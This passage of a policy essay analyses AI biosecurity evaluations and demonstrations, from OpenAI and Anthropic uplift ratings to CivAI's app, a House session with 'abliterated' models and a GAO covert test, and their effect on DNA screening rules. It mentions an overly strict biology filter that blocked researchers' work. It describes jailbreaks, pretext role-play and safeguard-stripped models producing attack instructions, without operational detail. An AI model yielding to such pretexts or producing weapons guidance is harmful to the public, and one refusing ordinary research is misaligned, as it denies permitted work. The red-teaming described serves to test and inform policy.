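"Treated as reached" means the rating is a precaution. OpenAI reasons that a lack of laboratory skills is one of the main obstacles for beginners, so its four written tests cover troubleshooting. Astra passed the expert threshold on three of them, and OpenAI thinks two of those may now be too easy to be useful. On the fourth, about mistakes in commonly published procedures, Astra scored 41%, below the threshold of 54%. OpenAI also considered outside testing and earlier laboratory studies, and it says further studies of that kind may change the rating.

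For the higher level, OpenAI used four tests of biological design and prediction, mostly based on unpublished experimental data so that the model couldn't have memorized the answers. Astra missed the threshold on all four. OpenAI set those thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts and calls them preliminary, so a narrow pass or failure by a future model would be hard to interpret.

Anthropic relies more on specialists who try to plan an attack with the model's help. In *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted twin, Claude Fable 5.1, the specialists rated uplift on a scale from 0 (no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (as good as a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while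 a third gave it 0. These ratings are experts' estimates, made without a comparison group that had only the internet.

The specialists' comments explain why Anthropic stopped short of the higher level. The model seldom produced new ideas, made some calculations that were off by a factor of ten or more, and described its plans too optimistically until someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. If that is typical, the model could be considerably more useful to an expert than to a beginner.

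Anthropic's confidence in this judgment has varied. In its June 2026 report on the earlier Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic also concluded that the model was below the CB-2 threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It said the model could still significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

A precautionary rating makes sense when a trial takes months and a mistake could kill many people, but it doesn't measure uplift. The definitions also don't state how much uplift would be enough, because they rely on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". Amazon's rule of 10% of the scale is somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders can check whether a model has met it.

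## How the demonstrations were used in policy debates

Rocco Casagrande took a box of test tubes to a White House briefing on biological risk in the spring of 2023, before anyone had run any of these trials. For the next three years, policymakers heard about the danger largely through staged tests. According to *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platform to develop such weapons. Anthropic published its own cases that month.

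### The box of test tubes, spring 2023

Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, led Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that Anthropic had asked to red-team its models. Anthropic let him brief the government on his findings. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes a box, slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, that held a dozen tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly. Kevin Esvelt had bought the synthetic DNA.

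Published accounts differ on which chatbot was involved. Bloomberg, as quoted by the chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2024) in *Biological weapons from AI?*, reported that Claude suggested the pathogen and gave tips on buying the materials. The New York Times reported that Esvelt had asked ChatGPT and that its instructions were accurate. The two men may have used both chatbots.

The tubes showed that someone could buy the ingredients. Nobody had assembled the contents, which weren't infectious without skilled laboratory work, so the display didn't test whether the instructions worked or whether a beginner could follow them. It was also a weak test of the companies that sell DNA, because the buyer was an MIT professor, the kind of customer a careful seller would approve.

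The blogger Chemjobber wrote, "God it's easy to fool non-scientists," and said Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak. The comparison goes too far, since DNA made to match a particular virus is much closer to the virus than a steak is. But officials without laboratory training would have had trouble judging how much work remained.

In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande told a Senate forum in December 2023 how his team had tested the models. Specialists wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of developing a biological weapon and asked each one at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and some critical ones nearly always.

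The team also tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, and asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The older versions did significantly worse, so Casagrande expected the next generation to make fewer mistakes. He wrote that a year earlier his team would probably have concluded that the risk was low.

He acknowledged that nobody had run a large comparison between chatbots and the internet, and called this a major shortcoming of the work so far. He presented preliminary results from the small RAND study, which Gryphon had helped to run. Teams with a chatbot had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, but not the scientific side. RAND's published result later showed no significant difference in the viability of whole plans, so a senator who heard only the preliminary results would have been more worried than one who waited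 for the published one.

### Amodei's testimony, July 2023

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same case in public between the White House briefing and Casagrande's statement. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that chatbots could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". He was more worried about future systems, and saw a substantial risk that they could fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years if progress continued and developers did not add safeguards.

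He asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to stored models, and to require new models to pass safety tests before release. He also asked for funding for research on testing, which he said was in its infancy. He acknowledged that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. His written requests did not include DNA screening.

The testimony gave no transcripts or scores, but Amodei offered senators private briefings.

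The two to three years in Amodei's prediction ended in July 2026. By then, the leading companies were treating their best models as able to help people with little training, but only as a precaution, and the main laboratory trial had found no significant benefit on its main outcome. Because Amodei had predicted a risk rather than a certainty, this evidence neither refutes nor confirms his prediction.

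Congress has been slow to take up his main request. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a senator asking that day, "Will the Senate actually act?" *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, September 2026) described politicians as swamped with things other than passing AI bills.

In August 2026 the White House briefed companies on a framework for reviewing new models before release, although companies can apparently decline to take part, according to Wright (2026) in *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump's Safety Theater Makes No Sense*. The administration had come to support such oversight that spring, after new models proved able to hack into computer networks, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Biology demonstrations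 therefore don't seem to have been the main reason for the change.

### What became of the DNA rules

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from companies. Screening means the seller checks the ordered sequence for dangerous material and checks who the customer is.

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, told federal agencies to draw up DNA screening standards within 180 days. Life-science projects would have to comply to receive federal funding, according to Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, remarked in *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* that readers might be surprised to find DNA rules in an order about AI. It took the rules as a sign that the White House saw biological risk as a major part of AI safety. The administration issued the screening policy in 2024.

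The AI debate therefore brought DNA screening into federal policy, but it is harder to establish how much Casagrande's box of test tubes contributed. The order came some months after the display, which had dramatized the weakness that screening is meant to fix. But scientists and think tanks had already complained that the industry was too lightly regulated. One of their examples, which did not involve chatbots, was researchers' 2017 announcement that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. Officials would still have had good reasons to write the same rule without the display.

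The policy also had a large gap because it applied only to buyers with federal funding. In November 2023, Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, asked a Senate subcommittee to close it by giving the health department the power to make every buyer use a seller that screens. He also asked Congress to require red-teaming of the riskiest models, with a federal agency auditing them.

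President Trump then revoked the 2023 order, and a later order called for a revised screening framework by August 1, 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. In mid-August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the revision had still not appeared. A White House official said the administration was strengthening the old policy, which the official called inadequate and technically limited.

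A shortage of staff may have contributed to the delay. Former officials said that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of Biden's term, and at times under Trump had nobody working only on that. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan still endorsed screening. It also proposed that sellers share data about suspicious customers, which would help because one seller may see only part of what someone is buying.

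### CivAI's private demonstrations

In January 2026, TIME reported that the nonprofit CivAI had given about two dozen private demonstrations in Washington to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* lists other audiences for presentations by CivAI's founders, Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, including federal standards staff, state lawmakers and police.

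In the Washington demonstrations, CivAI used an app that got Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce what looked like detailed instructions for making dangerous pathogens. Clicking on any step made the model explain it further. CivAI has not released the app to the public.

CivAI wanted policymakers to see for themselves what AI could do and take it more seriously. TIME doesn't mention any bill or rule that the founders asked for, or any that followed.

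TIME's reporter, who is not a biologist, couldn't tell whether the instructions would work. Hiregowdara said that independent biology and virology experts had found the steps largely correct, and that the models also gave practical tips of the kind people expect AI to lack. The article doesn't name the experts or give their number. Google said it couldn't verify the output because it hadn't been able to review the research, and that a weapons expert should assess both the prompts and the responses. That request was reasonable, and CivAI could have met it by letting a reviewer acceptable to both sides read the transcripts in confidence.

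Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached a dangerous level by Anthropic's measure. This doesn't contradict CivAI's experts, because Anthropic was assessing how much the model could help a novice, and a novice may fail even with correct instructions.

Hiregowdara said that senior congressional national security staff at one meeting were shocked, because lobbyists for a major AI company had told them two weeks earlier that safeguards prevented this. The lobbyists and CivAI could both have been right, since companies had tightened the safeguards on their newer models and the app used older ones. The staff needed to know whether the public could still use the older models and whether the app worked on the latest ones, but the lobbyists and CivAI each had an incentive to discuss only the models that supported their case.

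### The House session, April 2026

Three months after TIME's article, the House Committee on Homeland Security invited all House members to a closed-door session where they could try models without safeguards. Researchers from a counterterrorism center funded by the Department of Homeland Security gave the demonstration. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), a Politico story reprinted by the committee, mainly covers bombings, shootings and other attacks. One member mentioned a question about nuclear weapons, but none of the reported examples involved chemical or biological weapons.

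The researchers had asked two kinds of model to plan an attack on a public celebration. A model with its safeguards in place refused, while an "abliterated" model, whose refusal mechanism someone had disabled, gave step-by-step instructions. This design is better than the box or CivAI's app because it includes a comparison. If the two models were otherwise alike, the comparison shows what the safeguards were preventing.

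The demonstration didn't show whether the instructions were any good. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, told reporters that a model had answered his question about kidnapping a member of Congress in under three seconds, but the speed of an answer doesn't show whether it is useful. The presenters also concealed the models' names, so the members could not look up whether the unprotected ones were nearly as capable as the leading products.

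Andy Ogles, who chairs the committee's cyber subcommittee, was struck by how easy many of the tools were to obtain. His concern applies to open-weight models, but the review framework that the White House presented soon afterward, in August, exempts their developers and covers only companies that keep their models private. Wright suggests the reasoning is that other developers will fix any flaws as an open model spreads. That may work for ordinary bugs, but people who have deliberately removed a model's safeguards will not install the fix.

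### The DNA screening letter, June 2026

In early June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require DNA screening. Dozens of scientists and national security experts also signed, as did DNA manufacturers such as Twist Bioscience. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, reports that two think tanks organized the letter, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress.

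*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* asked for a legal requirement to screen orders of synthetic DNA and RNA and to keep records of them, which could help investigators trace a pathogen. Many sellers already screen voluntarily, but even if 19 of 20 did so, a determined buyer could order from the one that didn't. The letter's signatories wrote that "Congress should act this session" and that states should consider their own rules, based on existing guidelines so that the laws don't conflict.

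The letter described a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode, but did not say they already had. News coverage linked the letter to stronger evidence. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* cited models' scores on virology questions, and Quiroz-Gutierrez cited The New York Times' report on the chatbot transcripts. The Decoder also noted that scientists have known for more than 20 years how to rebuild viruses from synthetic DNA, which is a reason to screen DNA orders even if chatbots provide no additional help.

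This may be why people who disagree about AI signed the letter. Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) quotes one signatory, Ben Brooks, on its "unusual bedfellows". They included Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI.

The letter supported work already under way in Congress. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act was the first bill to propose mandatory standards, and five Republicans and five Democrats had written to the White House asking for them. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a new bill that would require sellers to screen orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless products. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation called the goal "bipartisan,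 concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". The bill was still moving slowly through Congress when the letter appeared.

### The response to GAO, November 2026

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO to covertly test four chatbots. When GAO released its report on November 18, she said that the same information "could be deadly in the hands of a terrorist", according to ABC News. The Associated Press ran its story under a headline about a senator vowing to hold hearings. By early December, it was too soon to tell how the report would affect legislation.

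The four companies told GAO that they test their systems continually and had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Kevin Walsh of GAO acknowledged these assurances but concluded that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state. Lawmakers could settle part of this disagreement by asking GAO to repeat the test on the current versions.

### Which demonstrations support which remedy

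A demonstration can be good evidence for one remedy and irrelevant to another, but policymakers have often treated the demonstrations as a single body of evidence for action on AI and weapons.

| Remedy | Demonstrations that support it | What they leave unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards | NBC News, The New York Times, GAO | How much harmless work the safeguards would block |
| Verified access for scientists | Esvelt's conversations under assumed roles | What to do about qualified people with bad intentions |
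| Outside testing | CivAI, GAO | Who would have to act on the results |
| Limits on open-weight release | The House session, NBC News | Whether the models were capable enough to matter |
| DNA order screening | The box of test tubes | Whether sellers would have stopped a suspicious buyer |

A transcript in which a chatbot answers a hazardous question is direct evidence that its safeguards failed, even if the answer was wrong. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told The New York Times that the safeguards were "like a flimsy wooden fence". How much stronger they should be depends on whether the answers would help anyone, which a transcript can't show. CivAI's demonstrations support the narrower step of withdrawing older models or giving them the protections of newer ones.

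**Verified access.** Esvelt has sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist when questioning chatbots. His results show that the story a user gives is a weak basis for judging a request. He wants companies to withhold a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users. In comments to the federal standards agency, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan had earlier recommended know-your-customer standards like those that banks follow.

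Such checks would stop an impostor but not a real scientist with a harmful project, and the biological cases Anthropic published in September 2026 involved scientists. Companies would also have to decide whether a student, a small company or a researcher in another country qualifies.

The staff who met both CivAI and the lobbyists heard confident but conflicting accounts, and had no neutral party to tell them which was right. Google could not check CivAI's output, and a confidentiality agreement kept David Relman from naming the product that had alarmed him. A government tester with access to the models and the authority to report problems could have helped in each case.

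*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the federal AI testing center also examine biological design tools, specialized models for designing things such as proteins. The testers in the public demonstrations used chatbots, so their results offer no guidance on these tools.

The case for limiting open-weight models depends on a model being both unprotected and capable. NBC News showed that a jailbreak worked almost every time on OpenAI's open models but had no specialist's scores for the answers, and the House session left out the models' names. American limits would also do little about foreign models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its tests of leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, suggested that they lacked comparable protections. OpenAI competes with the developers of those models, but Mindgard's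 results with Kimi are consistent with this.

**DNA screening** is the only remedy on the list that would work the same way whichever chatbot someone used, or if they used none. It would have no effect on chemical weapons, explosives or a toxin extracted from a plant, so the GAO test and the House session are not evidence for it.

Screening also has technical weaknesses. The New York Times describes a study in which AI tools generated thousands of variants of dangerous sequences that screening software missed, although the researchers proposed a fix. CSIS expects that screening based on lists of known threats will miss more AI-designed agents over time. A law that required sellers to pass regular tests would therefore stay effective longer than one that specified today's method, which could go out of date quickly.

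### Critics and replies

Chemjobber's complaint about the test tubes also applies to other demonstrations. A live display is meant to produce a reaction, and accounts of "shocked" staff and "chilling" answers describe reactions rather than measurements. The demonstrators reply that companies need the warning. "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix," Esvelt told The New York Times. That justifies showing the results to the company, but it is a weaker argument for showing them to lawmakers, who can't fix a chatbot and need to know how often it gets things wrong. Casagrande told lawmakers in a written statement that the models often made mistakes, but gave no error rate.

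Companies often object that a demonstration used an old model. Older models usually have weaker safeguards, so these tests can exaggerate how easily people can get answers now. But older models also usually have less knowledge, as Casagrande found, so the tests can understate how useful a current model's answers would be to someone who got past its safeguards.

Some testers, including Esvelt and the founders of CivAI, want to influence policy. That is a reason to check their work rather than ignore it, and disclosing the interest makes checking easier. Esvelt's slides for a California Assembly committee, *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (2025), include one headed "Personal history/bias" that lists his research on gene drives, a way of spreading engineered genes through wild populations. CivAI says outside experts checked its results, but this would be more convincing if it named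 them.

AI companies may also gain from the rules they ask for. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute argues that the companies can no longer oppose all regulation, so each is trying to put itself "in the driver's seat" (AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*). *AISN #35*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, describes how companies had earlier called for regulation in public but favored permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings with congressional offices.

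How much self-interest undermines a proposal depends on the proposal. Compulsory testing of AI models could favor large companies, which can most easily afford it, although Amodei conceded that it might slow his own company down. DNA screening puts the cost on a different industry, so AI executives could easily support it, and their support is little evidence of whether they would accept strict rules for themselves. The DNA manufacturers that signed also have an interest, because those that already screen would no longer lose business to sellers that don't. Their interest coincides with the public's, since a dangerous buyer would look for a careless seller.

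Scientists worry most that restrictions will hinder research. Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford who used AI to design a virus that kills harmful bacteria, told The New York Times that he sees "tremendous upside" in the technology. He acknowledges that the newest version of his tool could also invent toxins. Before Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5's biology filter, researchers had complained that it was too strict.

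Esvelt replies that approved scientists would keep their access. That would protect established laboratories better than newcomers, and it depends on companies approving people quickly. None of the published accounts of the White House display, CivAI's app, the House session or the GAO test mentions harmless control questions, so they gave the lawmakers and officials who relied on them no information about how many ordinary biology questions a stricter chatbot would refuse.
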